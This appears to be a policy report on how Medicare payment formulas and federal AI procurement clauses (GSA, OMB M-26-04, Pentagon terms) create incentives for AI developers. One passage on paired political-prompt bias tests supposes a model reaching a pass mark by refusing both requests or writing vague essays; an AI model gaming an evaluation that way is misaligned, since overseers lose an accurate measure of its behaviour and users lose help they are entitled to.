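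Bettelheim notes that automation could also leave Medicare paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it. Suppose a $100 fee is based on 20 minutes of a doctor's time and new software cuts this to two. Until Medicare lowers the fee, the doctor can earn ten times as much per hour and can share much of the gain with the vendor. Developers would then have a strong incentive to automate whichever services Medicare overpays for most. The Civil War prices also encouraged inventors to save labour, but were so low that the government got much of the benefit.

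CMS has started to ask for better evidence. Its November roadmap proposes tying payment to outcomes for some kinds of care, and the agency is closing an easier route to the hospital add-on payment. Products with the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which is meant for promising devices for serious conditions, have been able to qualify without proving that they improve care. Aidoc's CT tool qualified this way. Companies that apply for fiscal 2028 or later will have to show that their product substantially improves diagnosis or treatment, as Viz.ai did for its stroke tool in 2020.

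This gives developers a reason to run clinical studies, but it may discourage smaller ones. A $5 million trial would cost as much as Medicare's maximum add-on payments for about 36,000 uses of Aidoc's tool, and those payments go to the hospital rather than the developer.

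## Payment for health outcomes, savings and quality scores

Besides paying fees for each use, Medicare uses formulas to pay for results, such as lower blood pressure, money saved or fewer patients returning to hospital. Under these formulas, the company or hospital that Medicare pays chooses the software, so the details of the formula largely determine which software is worth building.

### ACCESS and its health targets

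In July 2026 Medicare began ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year programme in which companies manage patients' chronic conditions, often through apps, connected devices and AI. Medicare makes outcome-aligned payments, paying a company in full only if enough of its patients reach set health targets. One of the programme's stated aims is to steer what developers build. Writing for the CMS centre that runs ACCESS, Sutton and Shiff (2025) said in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* that such payments "channel innovation toward value rather than volume".

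CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* caps what a company can earn for a patient's first year. The cap is $360 for early risks such as high blood pressure, $420 for diabetes, kidney disease or heart disease, and $180 for either chronic pain or depression and anxiety. Companies can earn half as much in later years, except for chronic pain, which has no later payment. Medicare pays 80% of these amounts and the patient owes the rest, though the company may waive the patient's share.

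In the $360 group, a patient's systolic blood pressure must end the year below 130 or at least 15 points lower than it started. The patient must also either lose 5% of their weight or have a body mass index below 30 without having gained more than 5%. People with prediabetes or abnormal cholesterol have additional targets. A patient who misses any required target or stops responding to the company counts as a failure.

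Medicare pays half the money during the year and holds back the rest until the results are in. The formula comes from CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*:

share of full payment = A / 50%, with a minimum of 50% and a maximum of 100%

A is the percentage of the company's patients who met all their required targets. A second test cuts the payment by up to 25% if more than a tenth of patients start certain overlapping treatments elsewhere. Only the larger of the two cuts applies.

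Suppose a company has 1,000 first-year patients in the $360 group and passes the second test. Medicare's share of the full payment is $288 per patient.

| Patients who met every target | Share of full payment | Medicare pays |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | $144,000 |
| 250 | 50% | $144,000 |
| 400 | 80% | $230,400 |
| 499 | 99.8% | $287,424 |
| 500 | 100% | $288,000 |
| 700 | 100% | $288,000 |

Each success between 250 and 500 is worth $576 to the company, twice Medicare's full payment for a patient, so falling one patient short of the threshold costs only that much. Successes outside this range bring in nothing extra. A company that expects 600 successes therefore has no direct financial reason to seek a 601st, although CMS plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were.

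### Why patients near a target are worth most

An individual patient either meets the target or misses it. Someone who goes from 160 to 145 counts as a success, while someone who goes from 160 to 146 counts as a failure, even though their health is practically the same. The company therefore gains most by spending on patients who would miss the target without extra help but can meet it with that help.

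Suppose the company expects about 400 successes and can buy extra coaching for $50 a patient. If coaching raises one patient's chance of meeting every target from 40% to 65%, it is worth 25% of $576, or $144. For a very ill patient whose chance rises from 5% to 10%, it is worth $29, and for one whose chance rises from 95% to 98%, $17. Only for the first patient is coaching worth more to the company than it costs. Software that predicts these chances would therefore be valuable to the company even if it didn't make the coaching work any better.

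CMS anticipated part of this problem. A 15-point fall is enough, so a patient who starts at 180 does not have to reach 130, and companies have less reason to avoid people with very high blood pressure. But a patient who starts at 134 needs a fall of only five points, and blood pressure often varies by that much from day to day.

A company is also more likely to succeed with patients who have fewer conditions. If a patient has an independent 80% chance of meeting each target, the chance of meeting both targets is 64% for a patient with two, and the chance of meeting all four is 41% for a patient with four. The company would earn the full $288,000 for a thousand patients with two targets each, but about $236,000 for a thousand patients with four, who probably need more care.

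The easiest patients may be those who already meet every target at the start. A company normally receives the lower, later-year rate for them. But in the two groups that cover heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, it receives the full first-year rate if another clinician referred the patient, and it only has to keep the patient's results where they are.

The rules limit this kind of selection. A company that agrees to treat a group of conditions cannot exclude any of them, and it can remove patients only for reasons such as moving away or losing contact, but it can still choose whom to advertise to. Sutton and Shiff hope that ACCESS will encourage AI that identifies people who could benefit from the programme. Similar software could rank those people by how likely they are to earn the company its payment.

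The timing rules also leave some room for gaming. Companies can submit final results up to 90 days before the end of the year, or 180 days for pain and mental health, and a success still counts if the patient later gets worse. A company that gets daily readings from a connected blood pressure cuff might be able to submit results from a week when the readings were good.

CMS will be able to detect some cases where a company enrols people who would have improved anyway, because it randomly assigns about a tenth of eligible applicants to a control group in the first year. Similar people in that group should improve too. However, the payment formula doesn't use results from the control group, so the company gets paid for the improvement even if it did nothing to cause it.

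### Who joined at these prices

About 150 organisations joined the first group. According to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*, they include the AI-doctor start-up Doctronic, the device makers Withings and Whoop, and Aledade, which supports groups of doctors. Three large digital health companies, Omada, Hinge and Sword, did not join. Omada's president supported the idea of paying for outcomes but said the rates would not cover the cost of good care.

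Brandon Ballinger, co-founder of Empirical Health, a participating heart-health start-up, said that Medicare had set the rates low so that "you have to use software, not just headcount". Neil Batlivala of Pair Team, another participant, agreed that rates had to be low to encourage the use of AI. Withings could manage on the low rates partly because it makes its own devices and spends little on marketing. If Ballinger and Batlivala are right, the rates work like the low fixed price that pushed Civil War limb makers towards cheaper production.

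A low price could also attract companies that provide very little care. A company whose AI agent costs $40 per patient per year would make money on Medicare's minimum payment of $144 even if nearly every patient missed a target. CMS can expel companies with poor results, so this would probably not work for long. Ashul Govil, medical director of Story Health, one of the participants, said that most of the 150 participants had never really delivered care or shown real outcomes for patients.

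The price clearly influenced which firms took part, but there is not yet good evidence that it changed their products. Many of them already sold similar services to employers and private insurers, and the first patients will not finish their year until July 2027. Developers have reason to expect the market to grow. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that the programme will add heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco next spring. Insurers with 165 million members have also agreed to align with its payment approach, according to Fierce Healthcare.

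### WISeR and a share of the savings

The second programme, WISeR, pays AI companies when Medicare spends less. Since January 2026, it has required doctors in six states to get prior authorisation, or approval before treatment, for more than a dozen kinds of procedure in traditional Medicare. These are procedures that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. One company per state reviews the requests with the help of AI.

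The basis for the payment, as described by the National Law Review, is the number of requests that Medicare did not pay for, multiplied by the average past payment for that service in the region. The company receives a percentage of this amount, which CMS then adjusts with a quality multiplier. In simplified form:

payment = N × P × s × q

Under Medicare's WISeR model, a company's payment is the number of unpaid requests multiplied by the average past payment, the company's percentage and a quality multiplier. If the percentage is 10% and the multiplier is 1, the company earns $60 for turning down a $600 injection and $900 for turning down a $9,000 skin treatment, but nothing for approving either. Developers therefore have the most reason to improve their software on expensive treatments. The potential savings also vary by state. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR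 Model* puts spending on skin substitutes at $143 per person in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma.

Several safeguards apply. A human clinician must review every denial. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* notes that the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with another clinician. The company is paid only if no resubmission succeeds within 120 days. CMS also audits decisions and measures how quickly companies make them.

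These rules make wrong denials less profitable but not unprofitable. If doctors overturn 80% of wrong denials for the $9,000 treatment, each wrong denial still earns the company an average of $180 before costs. Only the audits, the quality multiplier and the threat of losing the contract can make a wrong denial worse for the company than a correct approval. Many state laws restrict paying reviewers based on their decisions, and the *CMS Payment Model Navigator* describes WISeR as a departure from such laws.

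### What happened to care under WISeR

The first months went badly. In letters that Hanson describes, CMS warned four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or suspicious patterns of denials. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its limit was three days. Innovaccer, which owns Story Health, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal in Ohio. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, staff said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two weeks.

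The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters and about 1,000 pages of earlier records by suing CMS. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports 5,944 denials. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests the companies received and how many denials doctors later overturned. The companies mostly blamed their problems on a rushed start. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

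The evidence on how many procedures took place is much better. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country in an October 2026 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the study.

| Service | Change in WISeR states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
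| Other WISeR services | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% |

The services in the last row are a useful check, because a general fall in medical care in those six states would have reduced them too. The difference for them was small and not statistically significant, so prior authorisation probably caused most of the fall in the other services. The effect weakened in the second quarter, perhaps because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted or because some patients had only postponed treatment. Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful.

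This result is strong evidence that the programme changed care, but it does not show that paying companies a share of savings changed the AI. A company on a flat fee might have denied just as many requests, and private insurers were already using similar tools. To compare the two, CMS would have to pay some companies a flat fee and others a share of savings for reviewing the same services. WISeR may not last long enough for that, since opponents in Congress could use the next spending bill to end it.

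### Readmission penalties and prediction tools

In October 2012 Medicare began penalising hospitals when too many patients returned within 30 days of discharge. The penalty first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. In simplified form, each condition adds

share of the hospital's Medicare payments × (hospital's readmission ratio − median ratio of similar hospitals)

if the hospital does worse than the median. The ratio compares the hospital's readmissions with the number expected for patients as ill as its own, and the total penalty cannot exceed 3% of its basic payments. If heart failure accounts for 5% of a hospital's payments and its ratio is 1.10 when the median is 1.00, the penalty is 0.5%. On $100 million of payments, that comes to $500,000 a year, which is enough to interest a hospital in software that identifies patients likely to return.

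Researchers had started building tools to predict readmissions before Medicare introduced its penalties. *Risk Prediction Models for Hospital Readmission* (Kansagara et al., 2011) found 26 of them, most of which predicted poorly. One widely used score, LACE, came from Canada, where the penalties do not apply. The penalties probably increased demand, and American researchers often mention them as a reason for their work. But hospitals already wanted to prevent readmissions, and record systems were making the necessary data much easier to obtain.

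The usual measure of these tools is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who returns than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. LACE scored 0.68 in its original validation, but *Predicting readmissions* (Cotter et al., 2012) found an AUC of only 0.55 among older patients at a British hospital. The HOSPITAL score did better, with an AUC of 0.72 when *International Validity of the HOSPITAL Score* (Donzé et al., 2016) tested it on about 117,000 patients in four countries.

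An accurate prediction prevents a readmission only if staff act on it, for instance by telephoning the patient or correcting a prescription. Some high-risk patients will return whatever the hospital does. As with ACCESS, a hospital would therefore gain more from software that finds patients whose outcomes staff can change than from software that only predicts risk.

A hospital can also lower its ratio by recording more illnesses, because this raises the number of readmissions Medicare expects. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody and colleagues, 2019) attributes about half of the apparent improvement in the penalised conditions to a change in the claims system that let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. The added diagnoses made patients look sicker on paper, even if hospitals did not cheat.

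### Sepsis alerts

Since October 2015 Medicare has also measured how hospitals treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within three hours of its onset, staff must test the patient's blood for lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics. Some patients need further steps, and missing any required step counts as a failure. At first Medicare paid hospitals only for reporting their results, but the score has affected their payments since fiscal year 2026.

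The measure gives hospitals a reason to buy sepsis alerts, but it did not create the idea. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, developed its sepsis model using records from 2013 to 2015, mostly before the measure began. New York had already required hospitals to adopt sepsis protocols, and sepsis kills enough patients that hospitals had good reason to look for it anyway.

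Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis prediction model before outsiders had properly tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic later overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

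A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the model partly relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, by which point an alert is of little use. The model's AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay but 0.53 for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

Medicare's measure scores the hospital's treatment, not the software, so it would not have exposed this weakness. It also rewards completing the steps on time, so a tool that reminds a nurse about a missing lactate test could raise the score without detecting any case earlier. Rhee and colleagues reported in 2021 that lactate testing at 114 hospitals rose from 55% of patients with suspected sepsis in late 2013 to 77% in late 2017, but they found no improvement in deaths that they could attribute to the measure.

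Other sepsis tools have done better. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) studied an alert at two emergency departments in San Diego. After the departments introduced it, completion of the required steps rose by 5 percentage points and deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 points. This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the gain. The study still shows that a hospital can improve its score and its patients' survival together.

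### AI note-taking and sicker-looking patients

AI note-taking tools listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. Doctors mainly want them to reduce paperwork, but the record also affects payment. A doctor can charge more for a complex visit than for a simple one, and Medicare pays private plans more for patients with more recorded illnesses:

payment to the plan = base rate × risk score

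The risk score adds points for age, sex and each recorded group of conditions. For a typical older person living at home, diabetes adds 0.166 and heart failure 0.360. If the base rate is $12,000 a year, recording heart failure brings the plan about $4,300 before Medicare's general adjustments. Plans often share such gains with doctors.

Coding intensity is the number and severity of illnesses recorded for the same patient. In March 2025 MedPAC estimated that higher coding intensity in private plans would cost Medicare about $40 billion that year. Most of the practices responsible, including reviews of old charts and home visits to look for diagnoses, are older than AI note-taking. AI tools could raise coding intensity further by making thorough records almost effortless.

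Early reports suggest that records do change. *Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) describes results from two organisations. Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more diagnoses per visit that count towards risk scores, and its doctors' billable work rose by 11%. At Texas Oncology, the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. These are customers' own figures and have no comparison group, so they are weak evidence of how much of the change the tools caused.

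A better study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect on billing. It compared doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted the tools with those who did not. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (the units Medicare uses to price doctors' services) a week, an increase the researchers valued at about $3,000 a year per doctor. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, which could account for most of the extra billing. Insurers did not reject more of their claims.

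The time savings are modest too. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of two products at the University of California, Los Angeles. Doctors using one spent about 10% less time on notes than the control group, while the other made no clear difference. A vendor whose product saves only a few minutes has a strong reason to add features that suggest diagnoses or billing levels, so it can promise customers more revenue.

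AI that shortens visits can lower a doctor's income. HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who bills by time and whose average visit falls from 30 minutes to 15. The doctor earns less per visit unless the payment rules change. A developer might reasonably build a product that writes longer notes instead of one that shortens visits.

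### The reply that old records were incomplete

Defenders of note-taking tools say the tools record illnesses that doctors used to leave out. This is plausible, since a doctor may discuss a patient's kidney disease and then type only "high blood pressure". MedPAC has long observed that even permanent conditions can disappear from a patient's Medicare claims from one year to the next, so an increase in recorded diagnoses does not prove exaggeration.

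But accurate records can still lead Medicare to overpay. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have kidney disease, which costs an extra $2,000 per patient to treat, or $400,000 in total, but doctors have recorded it for only 100. When Medicare calculates its payment formula from these records, it spreads the extra cost of the other 100 across the 900 patients without a recorded diagnosis. Under this formula, Medicare pays about $222 for every patient and another $1,778 for each recorded case, which adds up to the correct $400,000.

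If an AI tool then records all 200 cases, Medicare pays about $578,000 under the same formula. Every new diagnosis is correct, but the patients cost no more to treat, so Medicare overpays by 44%.

Medicare can recalculate the formula from the fuller records, so that it pays $2,000 for each recorded case and nothing extra for patients without one. A plan whose doctors still recorded only half their cases would then receive $200,000 for the same $400,000 of care, and would have to buy a note-taking tool to cover its costs. Recalculation can therefore protect Medicare's budget while further increasing demand for software that finds diagnoses.

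Another option is to stop paying more for particular distinctions. Medicare used to pay more for diabetes with complications than without. Its current formula adds the same 0.166 for both, so a tool that finds a complication no longer increases payment through the diabetes category.

Auditors could also test whether the new diagnoses are real. If a clinic keeps the recording of a visit, they can check whether the doctor discussed the illness, which they could not do with a typed note. They can also look for later treatment. In October 2024 the health department's inspector general estimated that private plans had received $7.5 billion in 2023 for diagnoses found only in health assessments or chart reviews, with no other record of care.

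## Federal clauses on truthfulness and neutrality

Medicare's formulas reward things officials can count, such as patients who reach a blood pressure target. Since July 2025 the US government has also tried to influence whether chatbots' answers are truthful and politically neutral, which is much harder to count. It has relied mainly on contract clauses, whose wording changed a great deal between the president's order and the final text.

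### The order and the reasons for it

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them, so a federal speechwriter can still ask for a one-sided speech.

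Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models but, as a buyer, has an obligation to avoid ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) quotes one of his examples, AI that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Google's Gemini had done this in February 2024. Within days of the first complaints, and 17 months before the order, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, so it didn't need a federal contract clause to make it act.

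The order also gave vendors a fairly easy way to satisfy the neutrality principle. They could disclose any ideological judgments by sharing a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), specifications or evaluations, which pushed the policy towards paperwork from the start.

### The documents vendors must supply

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04, requires agencies to put terms on the two principles into every new contract for a language model. Agencies must ask vendors for at least four things:

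- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- model, system or data cards, which summarise the training process, known risks and benchmark scores
- tutorials, developer guides or similar help for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask about system prompts, content filters, training that affects factual accuracy, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. It can request the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests too. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

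Neither list includes a test that the model must pass. Even the longer one covers only bias tests the vendor has already run, so a vendor that has never tested for bias would have little to hand over. Crowell & Moring note that the memo does not prohibit any particular model and that many developers already publish at least some of this material. A large developer could probably meet the minimum list with existing documents.

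The documents still carry legal risk. OMB advises agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which helps an agency end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A false statement generally has to be material for the law to apply. Courts don't treat a label as decisive, but it gives vendors good reason to check what they write about their models.

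M-26-04 has some large gaps. It exempts models that agencies acquire under free open-source licences, and it exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to those systems too. It also expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its department-wide instructions in May. That left perhaps 19 months, which gave developers more reason to write a new document than to redesign how they train models.

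### Three versions of one clause

Many agencies buy chatbots through contracts that GSA negotiates for the whole government, so its standard clause applies more widely than most. GSA published a first draft on 6 March 2026 and a revised one on 17 June. It issued the final clause in memo RGO-2026-01 in late September, and the clause took effect on 19 October.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
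|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Follow both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
| Partisan or ideological judgments | Banned, with DEI as an example of a dogma | Banned, without the DEI example | No ban |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap to be set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

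GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order in one respect. It banned developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments but left out the order's exception for judgments that the user asks for. Another term barred a system from refusing government requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA said that this term did not require anyone to retrain a model, but it did not say the same about the neutrality requirement.

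Of the three versions, the June draft was the most likely to change how developers build models, but it never took effect. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, warned that without the words "commercial efforts" a contractor could no longer use a model provider's normal practices as an excuse. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the neutrality rule also covered the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA not to apply the rule to good-faith decisions about training data.

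The final clause keeps almost all of the truth-seeking principle but drops nearly all of the neutrality principle. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the new duty as "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The model must still acknowledge uncertainty. Because the duty mentions training, it covers how developers build a model as well as how they describe it. But a vendor can make reasonable efforts and still sell a model that often gets facts wrong.

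Vendors did not win every change. The earlier drafts let an agency suspend a model only until the vendor had dealt with the problem, but the final clause has no such limit. Vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though GSA removed the list of principles from the clause, so they have to look them up in the order or M-26-04.

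A vendor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that makes a model's output more biased or less truthful, weakens the model's safety guardrails or degrades its performance. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). To meet the seven-day deadline reliably, a vendor would need to measure bias before and after each update, so the rule could encourage regular testing. In the March draft, however, the seven days began when the vendor identified the change, so a vendor that never measured bias would rarely have anything to report.

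The Pentagon kept more of the original language. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, its contracting policy chief John Tenaglia issued three templates (*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper, 2026). The first is a memo in which the office that needs the AI selects the documents to request. The second tells bidders what to submit, and the third contains contract terms. Tenaglia wrote that military buyers must comply with the White House directives, but they can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The templates are meant to enforce both principles. For the same model, a company could therefore face a neutrality requirement in an Army contract but only have to make a reasonable effort to provide factual answers in a civilian one.

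### A test, a pass mark and a consequence

A truthfulness or neutrality clause can become a training target only if it has a defined test, a pass mark and a consequence for failing, as the GALE translation programme did. So far, the federal clauses have a consequence but no defined test or pass mark.

GSA has reserved the right to run tests but has not committed to a particular one. The final clause allows automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. Under the March draft, the government would have used its own benchmarks and had no obligation to disclose them. The draft also classed the benchmarks as government data, which vendors could not use for training. In June, GSA added that it would disclose a benchmark if it cited biased AI as grounds for action against a vendor.

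As in the Pentagon's drone trials, this secrecy makes gaming harder but gives engineers a less specific goal. The military's January 2026 AI strategy called for benchmarks of model objectivity, which could eventually provide a more definite test.

There is no published pass mark either. M-26-04 leaves each agency to judge from the documents whether a model complies. OMB mentions one kind of bias test, in which the tester gives a model pairs of prompts on political topics. An agency could make this test a requirement.

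Suppose one prompt asks for an essay in favour of a tax rise and the other asks for an essay against it. A grader checks whether the essays are equally good. A model that refuses both requests treats the sides equally, as does a model that writes two vague essays. If the agency required equal treatment in 95% of pairs and measured nothing else, a developer could reach the pass mark by making the model less useful, so the agency would have to score helpfulness too.

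Chance would also affect the results. A model that truly treats both sides equally 94% of the time should fail, but it would pass a test of 200 pairs about one time in three.

Paired prompts also suit questions of value better than questions of fact. If a tester asks for proof that vaccines cause autism in one prompt and proof that they don't in the other, two equally persuasive essays would violate the truth-seeking principle. Before scoring the test, officials would have to decide which questions have a correct answer, which is often what political disagreements are about.

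An agency can suspend the model at once or end the contract. If it ends an order because of the vendor's failure, the vendor's share of the decommissioning costs is at most 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. That might hurt a small contractor but not a leading AI company. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year. At that price, the vendor's share would be at most 25 cents. Agencies will presumably pay much more once these introductory offers end. For now, a large developer probably has more to fear from the publicity of a suspension, or from a False Claims Act case over its documents.

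### Vendors, lawyers and the agency's reply

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many contractors objected to being responsible for models they had not built. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's probabilistic system, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to impose one across the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to federal agencies, said that contractors in such roles generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality.

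These are strong objections if the aim is to change the models themselves. A reseller can switch to another model or add its own instructions and filters, but it cannot retrain another developer's model. OMB acknowledged in M-26-04 that what an agency can learn or change through a third party depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

GSA responded by narrowing who has to comply. The final clause does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, and it passes obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for something similar, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense for data protection, the clause's main subject, but it gives the clause less influence over training, because a company that publishes a model for others to run may never handle any government data. The main contractor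 remains responsible and must use its "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

Legal critics worried more about what neutrality means. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles. She told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, agreed that the government should test models for bias, but objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because contractors cannot know what an official will consider ideological.

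EPIC, a privacy group, had joined McSherry's organisation and two others in a letter asking GSA to remove the neutrality requirement. They argued that an undefined standard could make models less accurate and pressure developers to modify them to suit a particular administration. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which also signed the letter, thinks the final clause carries less of this risk but still leaves an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

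An official who can suspend a model at any time could apply this kind of pressure without a benchmark, by asking informally for a change and leaving no record in the contract. The vendor might agree even if the federal order was small, particularly if it hoped for larger ones. But M-26-04 does call for written documents, and a vendor that has described its training and tests in detail can better dispute a vague accusation of bias.

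A GSA spokesperson replied that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had reduced duplicative compliance work, clarified contractors' obligations and made the clause more commercially workable. The reply addresses the complaints about cost and clarity better than the complaint about political discretion. As Tillipman acknowledges, GSA has limited freedom here because the president's order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles.

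### Signs of a response from developers

The clearest changes so far are in the contract text, which vendors and campaigners helped to soften. The clause has been in force only since 19 October 2026, and most large developers published model cards and usage policies before OMB asked for them. A new model card is therefore poor evidence of federal influence unless it contains something the developer previously left out.

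Two developers published new evaluations of political bias between the order and M-26-04, but these do not establish that either developer changed a model, or even its testing, because of the federal requirements. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 prompts and reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. In November Anthropic released a test that compares a model's answers to politically opposed prompts. The timing is consistent with a response to the order, but both companies sell to people of every political view, and Anthropic wrote that it had been training its models for even-handedness since early 2024.

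Developers may also have influenced OMB. Its example of a bias test, which uses pairs of political prompts, closely resembles the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. Researchers had used similar tests before, so OMB could have found the idea elsewhere. If it did borrow from developers, its request for such results mostly rewarded work they had already done.

The seven-day notices could eventually provide better evidence, because each would record a change in a particular model and roughly when it happened. However, vendors have to report only changes for the worse, so a developer that made its model more neutral to please the government would not have to report it.

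## Military terms on refusals, permitted uses and release speed

GSA's March draft would have barred a chatbot from refusing government requests on the basis of its vendor's policies. The Pentagon has pursued the same aim much harder. When one developer declined its terms, the administration tried to cut that developer off from the whole federal government. The Pentagon also wants each new model soon after its public release.

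### Three demands in the January strategy

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January, contains three demands that directly affect developers.

| Subject | Demand | Deadline for officials |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The latest models in military use within 30 days of public release | None stated |
| Objectivity | Benchmarks for how objective a model is | 90 days (9 April 2026) |
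| Permitted uses | "Any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services | 180 days (8 July 2026) |

Hegseth wants speed and objectivity to be primary criteria when the department chooses a model. "Any lawful use" is a contract term that lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the vendor's usage policy prohibits.

The speed criterion rewards a developer for preparing its military release alongside the public one, for instance by starting the security paperwork early. A developer that finishes the public model first and then spends three months tuning a separate version for intelligence analysts scores worse. The criterion does not measure whether the new model is better at military work than the old one.

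Thirty days also leaves little time for some kinds of testing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes the usual procedure for the company's model, Claude. Before each new version goes into use, cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security. They also give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with set baselines and human answers. Each new Claude model completely replaces the old one, so evaluators can't test only the parts that changed.

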